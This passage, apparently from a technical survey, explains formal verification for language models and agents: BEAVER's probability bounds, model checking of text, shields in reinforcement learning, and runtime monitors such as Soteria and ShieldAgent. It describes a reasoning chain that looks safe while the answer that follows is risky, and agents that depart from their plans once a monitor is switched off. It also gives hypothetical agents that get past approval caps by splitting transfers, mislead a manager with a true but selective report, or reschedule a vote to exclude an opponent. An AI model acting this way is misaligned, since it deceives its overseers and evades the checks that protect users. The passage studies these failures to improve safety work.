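*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds that don't depend on chance. Suppose a model gives reply A with probability 0.6, gives reply B with probability 0.3, and begins its reply with C with the remaining probability of 0.1. The oracle allows A and prohibits B. The probability of an allowed reply is then at least 0.6 and at most 0.7, whatever comes after C. If one more run of the network shows that a reply beginning with C ends there with probability 0.8, and the oracle allows that short reply, the lower bound rises by 0.08 to 0.68.

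BEAVER, their verifier, does this on a tree. The root is the empty reply, and each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Running the network once on a partial reply gives the probability of every possible next token. When a reply is complete, the oracle judges it. At any moment,

lower bound = total probability of the complete replies found to be allowed

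upper bound = 1 − total probability of the complete replies found to be violations.

The difference between the upper and lower bounds is the probability of everything still unresolved. To save time and memory, the program drops very unlikely tokens, but it counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds stay valid. A user can stop the search at any point and still have valid bounds.

The program always expands the likeliest partial reply next. The researchers prove that this order is optimal for reaching a given *tolerance* ε, meaning that no unresolved reply, partial or complete, has a probability above ε. Adding a token never makes a reply more probable, so any verifier must expand every partial reply above ε, or one of them would remain unresolved. The program expands only those replies, because it takes the likeliest first.

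Expanding the most probable partial reply first, as BEAVER does, isn't always the fastest way to a verdict. Suppose one partial reply has probability 0.20 and branches into thousands of phrasings, while another has probability 0.15 and almost always ends at the next token. BEAVER starts with the more probable one, although expanding the other would narrow the bounds sooner. In one test on a coding task, an alternative rule that favoured branches near known violations certified 73 prompts as safe instead of 54, but it needed 30 per cent more runs of the network.

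Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but add up only the probabilities of violating replies. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, they proved a violation probability of at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ after generating 1,000 tokens, while sampling gave an interval of 0 to 5.2 per cent. Because their method gives only a lower bound, it can show that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe.

### Results for five models

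Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks:

- In the privacy task, the model sees five names with their email addresses, then a sixth name. A reply violates the oracle if it contains any of 3,294 listed addresses from Enron, an energy company whose emails became public.
- In the coding task, the model continues a C or C++ program that stops just before an insecure line. A reply violates the oracle if the code matches one of 64 patterns for insecure code.
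- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence. A reply violates the oracle if Detoxify, a neural network that rates text, gives it or any beginning of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

Each task had 300 prompts with instructions designed to provoke a violation. Replies could be at most 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the others. A prompt counted as risky if the violation probability was above 10 per cent and safe otherwise. It remained undecided if the bounds were not enough to determine which it was.

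| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Coding: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

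Verification took about two minutes per prompt for coding and toxicity, and a few seconds for privacy. That is fast for models of this size. The method runs the network on one exact input at a time, so unlike α,β-CROWN, it doesn't have to bound what happens inside the network.

BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling program on the toxicity task, 1.2 times as many on the coding task, and about the same number on the privacy task. The sampling program also had to give certain results, so it added up the exact probabilities of the different replies it drew, and repeated replies added nothing. An ordinary statistical test would do much better on the risky toxicity prompts. BEAVER's main advantage over such a test on these prompts is that it gives certainty instead of high confidence. For Gemma-3-12B, toxic replies made up at least 68 per cent of the probability on average.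 If seven of ten sampled replies are toxic, the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 35 per cent, far above the 10 per cent limit. Ten replies take at most 320 runs of the network, compared with BEAVER's average of 595 for this model.

The bounds are proved only for the probabilities the program received. Repeating the same verification changed 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts, because the software running the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. Rounding causes the same problem for other verifiers.

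### Why so few prompts are certified safe

In the toxicity task, three of the five models had at most one prompt certified safe, mainly because these models were risky on nearly all the prompts. In the coding task, between 40 and 54 per cent of prompts were certified neither safe nor risky, largely because of the method itself. The verifier has to find violating replies with a total probability above 10 per cent to certify a prompt risky, but allowed replies with a total probability of at least 90 per cent to certify it safe.

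That is difficult because a model can express the same harmless answer in many ways. In one experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues, a model decided 301 times in its written reasoning to refuse, but the verifier could certify only one of the answers that followed as safe. The refusals could be worded in so many ways that the probability of each wording fell below the tolerance. Addresses are short and leave little room for rewording, which helps explain why the privacy task had many more safe verdicts.

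More computation increases the number of prompts that can be certified safe, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B on the coding task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised that number from 24 to 93 but required 28 times as many runs of the network. Restricting the model to more likely tokens helps more. With settings closer to those many developers use, 189 prompts were certified safe and 9 remained undecided. But these certificates hold only under those settings, which anyone with the weights can change.

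"Safe" is also a weak verdict for a widely used model, because it allows a violation probability of up to 10 per cent, or 100,000 violations in a million uses of the prompt. Proving a limit of one in a million would require resolving almost all the probability, including the many rare replies that the search leaves until last. Replies of 32 tokens are only a sentence or two, and longer replies would give the search more partial replies to expand.

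### Safe reasoning, risky answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often read it to judge whether the model is behaving safely. Wadhwa and colleagues used ten prompts per task. For each prompt, they sampled 50 chains from two such models, then bounded the probability of a violating answer after each chain.

In the toxicity task, the answer was certified risky after only 5.8 and 3.0 per cent of the chains that contained a decision to refuse. In the coding task, it was certified risky after 22 per cent (11 of 49) and 49 per cent (80 of 164) of the chains whose draft code passed the oracle. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then added. The finding doesn't show that the model changed its plan, but it matters to someone who relies on reading the chain, since the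 chain gave no warning.

### How close each oracle is to the harm

Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the chosen oracle. The three oracles differ considerably in how well they represent the harm.

The list of addresses comes closest to the harm, which is the disclosure of a private address, and a program can detect a listed address by comparing text. The oracle still misses addresses that aren't on the list and addresses written out as "name at company dot com". It also counts an address that the model generated from the pattern in the other five, which may reveal nothing from its training data. These errors are fairly small, and a company could use almost the same rule to protect a known list of customers.

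Code either has a security flaw or doesn't, but no program can determine which for all possible code, so the code patterns detect signs of a flaw instead. For example, copying a block of memory is dangerous if the block may be larger than its destination. A pattern can detect the copy without establishing whether earlier code checked the size, and it can miss a flaw that has no recognisable form.

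The toxicity classifier is the furthest from measuring harm. Nobody has proved that Detoxify recognises toxic text, and people disagree about what toxic means. A novelist may need an insult for a villain, and a news report may quote one to condemn it. The oracle checks every beginning of a reply as well as the whole, so a quoted insult can count as a violation before the model has generated the condemnation. The result also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

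The BEAVER paper responds that ordinary benchmarks use the same oracles, so an unreliable oracle would undermine them too. That is a good argument for preferring BEAVER to a benchmark with the same oracle. But connecting the certificate to harm would still require a bound on how often the oracle is wrong about the model's own replies.

Simpler oracles can be less accurate. In three of their four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would also count as harmful.

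### Model checking of text

Probabilistic model checking, an older technique for systems with random steps, computes the probability that a system ever reaches a state of interest. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, apply it to text by treating each partial text as a state and each new token as a step. At each step they keep the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold or the number of tokens reaches a set maximum. All other tokens lead to a single end state. The researchers look 2 to 10 tokens ahead and use computed scores for gendered words, sentiment, readability and similarity to a protected text.

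After the words "The player won because", Mistral-7B had a 3.65 per cent probability of producing male-leaning text within five tokens and a 0.30 per cent probability of producing female-leaning text. Calculating the first figure took more than 13 hours. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33 per cent probability of continuing with a close match to the original, compared with 6 per cent for the smaller Gemma-2B.

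These figures are exact only for the reduced set of texts. Keeping 80 per cent of the probability at each of five steps leaves 33 per cent at the end, so the true probabilities could be much higher than 3.65 and 0.30 per cent, and their order could be reversed. A result of zero doesn't rule out a violation.

A follow-up, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026), adds the omitted probability to the upper bound, much as BEAVER does. One of its test cases is a small model that plans how to manufacture a part. Each plan should begin with one operation that shapes the part, followed by any operations that remove material and then any that finish the surface. A version with 100 per cent accuracy on its test set still assigned more than 9 per cent of the probability to plans that greedy decoding would never select.

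The relevance gap is narrow here, as with ACAS Xu, because engineers already had an exact rule. A verifier could also check every possible input, since the six features that describe a part allow only 7,840 combinations. Open-ended text has neither an exact rule nor such a small set of inputs. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, used a judge model as the oracle and found that the probability of a harmful reply differed by about two orders of magnitude across four models whose most likely replies were all harmless.

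### Sampling prompts and conversations

A bound for one prompt doesn't cover other prompts. Researchers can extend it by defining a probability distribution over prompts and drawing a random sample. This gives a *statistical certificate*, which bounds how often violations occur across the distribution, with a stated confidence.

Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 300 prompts per task from 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of a request and a set of provoking instructions. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the combinations in the privacy task are risky for every model. Prompts that the certificate leaves open may also be risky, so the upper end of the interval doesn't limit the true share.

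*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for describing such distributions. A user writes a program that generates random prompts, often by choosing connected items from a graph, and specifies how to judge the replies. Using it with BEAVER, the researchers found with 95 per cent confidence that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under one adversarial distribution.

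The language can also describe conversations. In one example, each point in a graph is a question meant to provoke a harmful answer, and lines connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph gives the sequence of questions. The program runs many of these conversations and computes an interval for the probability that at least one answer is harmful. Because it evaluates each conversation as a whole, it doesn't have to multiply the bounds for each turn, as Liu and colleagues did, which made their guarantees shrink quickly.

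Such certificates suit a developer who can describe how people will use a model. They are less useful against an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random. If 300 random prompts all turn out to be safe, the share of unsafe prompts is at most 1.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but an attacker needs only one unsafe prompt and can search for it. The attacker can also use a prompt from outside the sampled distribution.

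### Every prompt up to a given length

A guarantee against attackers would have to cover all prompts. Agarwal and colleagues argued in October 2026 that such a guarantee is infeasible if only the length of the prompts is limited. The number of prompts grows exponentially with length, and a verifier that can only send prompts and read replies may have to try every one, because the model could behave badly on just the one prompt left untested. They conclude that practical verification needs a set of prompts with a symbolic structure, such as all the strings that fit a grammar or a logical formula.

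The argument is correct for verifiers that treat the model as a black box, but it doesn't rule out a proof that uses the network's weights. Interval and linear bounds already cover infinitely many images without trying each one. For language models, the obstacle is that these bounds become too loose. A grammar isn't enough by itself, because it may describe just as many prompts. The verifier also needs a description of the model that lets it reason about many prompts together.

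Agarwal and colleagues propose a *weighted automaton* for this purpose, a finite-state machine in which each token moves the machine between states and multiplies a running weight. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such machines and checking their properties. To build one, they rewrite a transformer's attention as a step-by-step calculation, record its output on many strings in a table, and compress the table into an approximate automaton.

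The conversion covers only single-layer transformers. It also has the same exponential growth that motivated it, because the table has a row for every possible beginning of a string up to a chosen length and a column for every possible ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table needs about 2.5 billion entries if beginnings and endings are at most one token long, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ if they are at most two.

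## Shields: proved limits on an agent's actions

An agent's network may be too large for any verifier to analyse, but it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Engineers can therefore put a smaller program, called a *shield*, between the network and the world, and prove that the two together never carry out a forbidden action. The proof is about the shield and a model of the environment rather than the network, so it applies to a network of any size, even after retraining.

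Researchers developed these shields for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, which maps observations to actions, to increase its total reward. The agent normally has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed a shield that prevents unsafe actions both during and after training.

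### Computing a shield

Engineers supply a safety rule and a model of the environment. They write the rule in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, its inflow valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. Half of the valve rule is

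G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

This means that whenever the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that.

A shield enforces *safety properties*, which are rules that can only be broken at a definite step. For example, "the tank never overflows" is broken at the step when the tank overflows. "The tank is eventually full" is not a safety property, because a tank that isn't full yet may still fill later.

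The model describes which states can follow each action. It can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real environment might do. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment chooses the worst possible outcome:

1. Start with every state that the rule allows.
2. Remove each state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state.
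3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The states that remain form the *winning region*, from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region. Bak and Tran also worked backwards from unsafe states in their study of ACAS Xu, but their analysis depended on the advice that fixed networks gave, whereas a shield is computed before the agent's behaviour is known.

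A smaller tank might have whole-number levels, of which only 1 to 4 are safe. Opening the valve raises the level by 1 or 2, and closing it lowers the level by 1 or 2.

| Level | Opening leads to | Closing leads to | Shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or −1 | Open |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 0 | Open |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 1 | Close |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 3 or 2 | Close |

Every level from 1 to 4 has a safe action, so no state drops out and the shield exists.

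Now suppose that level 4 is also unsafe. At level 2, opening might lead to 4 and closing might lead to 0, so level 2 has no safe action and drops out. Levels 1 and 3 then drop out too, because opening at 1 or closing at 3 might lead to 2. No states remain, so no shield exists. But if the engineers can refine the model by establishing that opening always adds exactly 1, a shield can keep the tank between 1 and 3 by opening at levels 1 and 2 and closing at 3.

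The 100-litre tank shows why a shield has to account for an action's later effects. Its shield blocks the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds and up to 2 litres can enter the tank each second. The game for this tank had 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. When the small tank is at level 3, a preemptive shield would offer only "close". A post-posed shield would let the agent choose "open" but replace that choice with "close".

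Post-posed shields can be added to an agent that is already trained. But an agent that trains behind one may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield prevents their consequences. Engineers can subtract reward for each correction, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The researchers tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the submarine game *Seaquest* and the tank. The shielded agents never broke the safety rules, earned at least as much reward as unshielded ones, and usually learned faster. In the driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. However, the environments were simple, and in the grid worlds the shield had an exact model. A coarser model would make the shield forbid more safe actions, which could reduce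 the reward.

### Accepting some risk

Requiring certainty can leave an agent with no permitted action, as in the tank where level 4 is unsafe. *Probabilistic shields* instead limit the probability of a violation. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) attributes this extension to 2020 work by Jansen and colleagues.

Suppose each valve action in that tank changes the level by 1 with probability 0.9 and by 2 with probability 0.1. At level 2, either action has a 10 per cent chance of an immediate violation. A shield with a limit of 5 per cent per step would permit neither. A limit of 10 per cent lets the tank run, but the risk accumulates. A tank that starts at level 2 has about a 40 per cent chance of a violation within ten steps. Engineers therefore have to choose a time period as well as a limit. They also need accurate probabilities, which are harder to establish than a list of possible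 outcomes.

### Continuous systems

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so a program can't list all its states. Engineers can instead describe the safe region with a *control barrier function* h, which is zero or more inside the region and negative outside it. A filter then permits only actions that keep h at zero or above.

For the car in the braking example, full braking reduces the speed by 8 m/s every second, so stopping from speed v takes v²/16 metres. If the car should stop at least 1 metre before an obstacle at distance d, a suitable function is

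h = d − 1 − v²/16.

If the car applies a share b of full braking, h changes at a rate of −v(1 − b) per second. The filter requires this rate to be at least −h, so h can shrink only more and more slowly and never becomes negative. Rearranging gives

b ≥ 1 − h/v.

With the obstacle 10 metres away and the car travelling at 10 m/s, h is 2.75, so b must be at least 0.725. The example's controller sets braking at 20 per cent, and the filter raises this to 72.5 per cent. Full braking always meets the requirement, so the filter always has a permitted action available.

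For more complicated systems, researchers train a network to represent the safe region, as in the competition's cersyve benchmark. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark has two of these *neural safety certificates* for each control task, one with only initial training and one that the benchmark's developers fine-tuned. The developers' wider set of tools also uses verification to guide training. Unlike a shield's guarantee, each proof covers a particular controller, so retraining the controller invalidates the proof. The tasks are also small. They have at most six state variables, while a six-joint robot arm has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint.

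### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that send email, run code or transfer money. The internet has too many states to list and solve as a game, so most systems check one proposed tool call at a time. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such monitors give guarantees for only one step or a short period. Because a monitor of this kind doesn't solve a game to look ahead, it may permit a series of actions that leaves the agent unable to finish its task without breaking a rule.

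*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a simple language for these rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. One of the paper's rules checks, before an agent transfers money, whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user to confirm the transfer if not. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action, or ask a language model to reconsider. Checking the conditions takes a few milliseconds.

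They tested hand-written rules on agents of three kinds:

- A coding agent received 750 risky instructions. Leaving out two categories in which its programs didn't contain the intended flaw, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs it tried to run. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.
- A simulated household robot had completed up to 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks in some categories. With the rules, it completed none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.
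- A simulated self-driving car obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios where it had previously failed.

The rules were written from descriptions of the same dangers, so these results show that rules can stop known hazards. In a harder test, OpenAI's model o1 wrote rules from a tenth of the coding and robot cases. These rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code in the remaining cases. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a recall of 71 per cent, which suggests that the rules missed nearly three in ten hazards. When told to protect important configuration files, o1 sometimes listed only those in its examples. When told to prevent harmful pouring, it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

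Some policies depend on earlier actions. An airline's agent, for example, may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already taken one of the flights. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses such policies as logical formulas over the whole record of tool calls. The formula for this policy requires an earlier check of the same reservation that found none of the flights had been taken. Another formula requires a refund amount to come from data in the reservation record, so the agent can't make it up.

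Soteria also restores some of the foresight that a step-by-step monitor lacks:

1. Before acting, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language, with branches for different tool results.
2. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, tries to prove that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policies.
3. If the proof fails, the model revises the plan, up to eight times.
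4. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule and shows the agent the remaining steps of the plan.

In tests of Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models, no run broke a formal rule. With the other methods compared, including AgentSpec, at most 93 per cent of runs in any benchmark were free of violations, whether or not the agent finished the task. Soteria's plans also helped agents finish their work. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation, against 56 per cent for the best alternative. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also describes a benchmark where blocking unsafe calls raised task success, because those calls would have silently corrupted data that the agent needed.

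On Toolathlon, a set of long tasks involving files and documents, the same model completed 18.6 per cent of tasks with Soteria and 30.2 per cent with no guardrail. With no guardrail, though, it completed only 11.6 per cent of tasks without breaking a rule.

### What is proved and what is judged

Soteria's perfect record comes from the monitor. In one test with GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the researchers kept the verified plans but switched off the monitor. Only 80 per cent of the airline tasks were then free of violations, because the agent didn't always follow its plan.

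With the monitor on, a score of 100 per cent is almost guaranteed, because the experiment counts violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. The score shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas express the airline's policy correctly. A language model drafted the formulas and people checked them clause by clause, but the researchers still had to correct some and add missing ones while auditing the results.

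*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) relies on language models for more of the process. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into temporal logic. When an agent proposes an action, language models, moderation services and search tools decide which conditions in the rules are true. A program then checks the logic. The system combines the rules using learned weights, so violating one rule doesn't always block the action. It uses weights because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and enforcing them all strictly could block too many safe actions.

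| System | Source of the rules | What decides whether a condition holds | What the formal check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | People or a language model | Short programs | The chosen response follows whenever the programs report a violation |
| He and colleagues | A language model, checked by people | The record of tool calls and results | No call breaks a formal rule, if the tools behave as described |
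| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, with optional expert review | Language models and other tools | The rule follows or fails, given those judgements |

ShieldAgent correctly judged 90 per cent of the recorded agent runs in one half of its benchmark and 92 per cent in the other. It wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of safe runs and identified 90.1 per cent of the broken rules. When it supervised a working web agent, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 23 to 51 per cent on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and from 68 to 81 per cent on a map site. These improvements are useful, but the figures are measurements of accuracy, not proofs. A correct logical check can still give the wrong answer if it relies on a false judgement about whether a condition holds.

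A *gate* must allow or block each action before it happens, can't undo an action, and must not interfere with an agent that obeys the policy. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise each violation from past actions and the facts it receives. For example, a gate can enforce a spending cap by adding up the transfers so far. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't force the agent to confirm a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that would have confirmed it.

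Soteria partly avoids this limit by checking plans in advance. One of its rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and the verifier checks that every successful path through the plan does so. If the agent then abandons the plan, the monitor can detect at the end that the agent never read the file back, but by then the file has already changed.

Ray also contrasts spending caps with a policy against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. The gate can check the recipient against a list, but only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal information. Engineers can calibrate such a judge on examples to limit how often it misses a violation. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short requests. With the limit set at 5 per cent, every judge had to block every request. We can infer little about the judges from this result, because each calibration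 used only 17 or 18 violations, too few for the method to certify a 5 per cent limit even for a perfect judge.

In tests with a working agent, a small judge model reduced successful attacks from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent of 949 runs, but it blocked 78 per cent of tool calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25 to 18 per cent. A larger judge blocked only 12 per cent of calls and reduced successful attacks to 3.2 per cent, but that reduction could have been due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 runs, the small judge prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when it was active. Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so the error rate on recorded examples isn't enough to predict how safe the whole system will be.

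### When the model or the sensors are wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shielded agent can't break the rule unless the environment first departs from the model. If the inflow to the small tank surges and adds 3 when the level is 2, the tank overflows even though the shield worked correctly. The car has the same weakness. On a wet road where full braking slows it by only 4 m/s every second, it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so it hits an obstacle 10 metres away whatever the filter does.

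If engineers have no model of the environment, a program can learn one from the agent's experience, as in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022). But the guarantee then applies to the real environment only if the learned model includes every outcome that matters. For language-model agents, descriptions of the tools serve as the model. Soteria stops the agent if a tool returns a result that the tool's description rules out, but the tool has already acted by then.

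A shield also needs an accurate reading of the environment's state. If the small tank's gauge shows 3 when the true level is 2, the shield closes the valve and the tank may run dry. In the *Seaquest* experiment, the agent received only images of the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real submarine has instruments that measure both, but a delivery robot that must keep away from children would need another network to recognise them, and the shield's proof would not cover that network's mistakes.

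Records of tool calls can also be incomplete. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the agent-security benchmarks it examined mostly omit approvals, times and changes of state. Without a record of approvals, a rule such as "delete data only after approval" can't be used to tell an approved deletion from an unapproved one. On those benchmarks, temporal rules only flagged risky types of action, and a list of keywords would have given the same results.

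### Choosing the rule

The rule "never delete files outside this folder" can be enforced exactly, but simple checks miss cases. The AgentSpec paper suggests searching the agent's code for a deletion command, but an agent could also delete a file through a different command or a script it downloaded. Checking how the file's address begins also fails, since "/work/../photos" begins with the permitted folder "/work" but leads to a different one. A stronger check would run in the operating system, which handles every deletion and can work out where each address leads. Engineers would also have to decide whether emptying a file counts as deleting it. They can close these gaps because the operating system has a limited set of file operations.

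The rule "Never send a misleading message" is much harder to enforce. Suppose an agent runs 3 of 40 tests on a program and reports, "All the tests I ran passed." The report is true, but a manager who assumes the agent ran all 40 may release faulty software. The same sentence would be harmless if the manager had asked for only those three tests. A gate could require every test report to state how many tests ran. That would fix this case, but it wouldn't stop the agent from praising a supplier while omitting last year's safety recall. A general rule needs a judge that can determine what the recipient believes and which facts matter, and the gate's guarantee is no better than that judge. Deceptive plans are even harder to prevent, since they may not involve any misleading message.

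An agent can also cause harm through a series of permitted actions. If it needs approval for transfers above £1,000, it can make twenty transfers of £900 and move £18,000 without it. A daily cap per recipient stops this, but the agent can then pay twenty recipients once each. A cap on the daily total stops that. Gates can enforce these caps because the harm is a sum of money that a program can calculate.

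Other combinations of actions involve no quantity to add up. Suppose an office agent is allowed to reschedule meetings and send invitations. It moves a vote to an hour when the only known opponent will be on a plane, then sends everyone an accurate invitation. The folder rule and the spending caps don't apply, and a ban on rescheduling would stop the agent from doing one of its main jobs. The engineers could forbid it to move a vote to a time when a member is unavailable, but it could still put the vote last on a long agenda, after the opponent has to leave.

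## Specifications that take their meaning from a learned model or internal features

Nobody has a formula for fog, a bird's beak or a request about growing pathogens. Researchers can instead train networks to add fog to a picture, find beaks, or expose what a language model represents internally. Several groups have built such networks into their specifications so that a verifier can check properties involving these concepts. Any mistakes the added networks make then become part of the specification.

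### Input sets from a generator

A *generative model* can turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Suppose a generator G takes a photograph x and a code z and returns the photograph with fog added. If y is the correct label, the specification is

for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, the classifier labels G(x, z) as y.

The verifier treats the generator followed by the classifier as one longer network. The precondition is still a ball, but of codes instead of images. A small change in the code can alter thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. A ball of pixel changes large enough to cover such alterations would also include many meaningless images.

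Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained such generators for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each generator ends in sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that verifiers can only enclose approximately. The researchers started with two straight lines around each sigmoid and tightened them only where the slack produced a false counterexample. For each kind of change, they took 100 images that the classifier got right and allowed 20 minutes per image:

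| Images and change | Certified at δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows aren't comparable because δ has no fixed unit. The generator determines how much shear or fog a code of length 0.1 produces, and the amount can differ between images.

Two classifiers had similar accuracy on generated sheared digits (78.7 and 79.5 per cent), but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37 per cent of the tested images for the first and 74 per cent for the second.

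"Real-world" overstates how natural these changes are, since a program produced the altered images the generators learned from. The fog certificates therefore apply to a learned imitation of simulated fog. Shear slides each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height, so engineers could have written the formula directly. The verification competition's distribution-shift benchmark also uses shear. The benchmark's combined network has 792 inputs, but 784 of them are the pixels of a fixed digit, so only eight vary.

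The MetaRoom benchmark doesn't need a learned generator, because it computes how a room would look from a slightly different camera position by projecting a dense 3D scan of the room.

### A taxiing aircraft

A generator can also connect images to physical positions, so that engineers can state a safety rule in metres. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. This rule is easy to write in terms of the aircraft's position, but the controller receives only pixels, and nobody can list all the images that show a runway.

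The researchers trained a generator that takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and a two-number code, and produces the camera image. The code accounts for other variation, such as whether a painted dash is in view. They joined the generator to the controller to form one network with four inputs. They then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to bound the steering angle in each one. From these bounds and the equations of motion, they computed which cells the aircraft could reach next.

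The resulting proof covers every image the generator can produce within the permitted range of codes. It shows that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a small enough heading error stays on it. If the error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. A guarantee about the aircraft's path is much closer to what people want than a guarantee about labels.

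Its weak point is the generator. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed only a 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the images were simplified from 200-by-360-pixel colour to 8-by-16 greyscale, and that a smaller network, which was easier to verify, replaced the first generator. Katz, Corso and colleagues also excluded codes near the edge of the permitted range, about 36 per cent of the total, because they often produced images with visible flaws.

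To check the generator's coverage, the researchers measured the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce. This exposed a serious fault in an alternative generator, which seemed to produce only views between the painted dashes. A proof based on that generator would have been equally valid mathematically but would have left out much of what the camera sees. The check is limited because it used the generator's training images instead of new ones.

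The 2026 competition reuses the combined taxiing network but checks only whether its output stays close to that of a simpler linear model. In another benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. If both networks make the same error about distance, the property holds even though the picture shows the vehicle at the wrong distance.

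### Requirements in plain words

In March 2026, Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, used existing AI models to translate ordinary sentences into specifications. One of their examples is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." Their program handles it as follows:

1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
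2. An object detector draws a box around the beak in a particular photograph.
3. The user approves or rejects the box. If the user rejects it, the program returns "unknown".
4. The program writes a specification that allows changes only inside the box and requires the label to stay the same.
5. An ordinary verifier tries to prove it.

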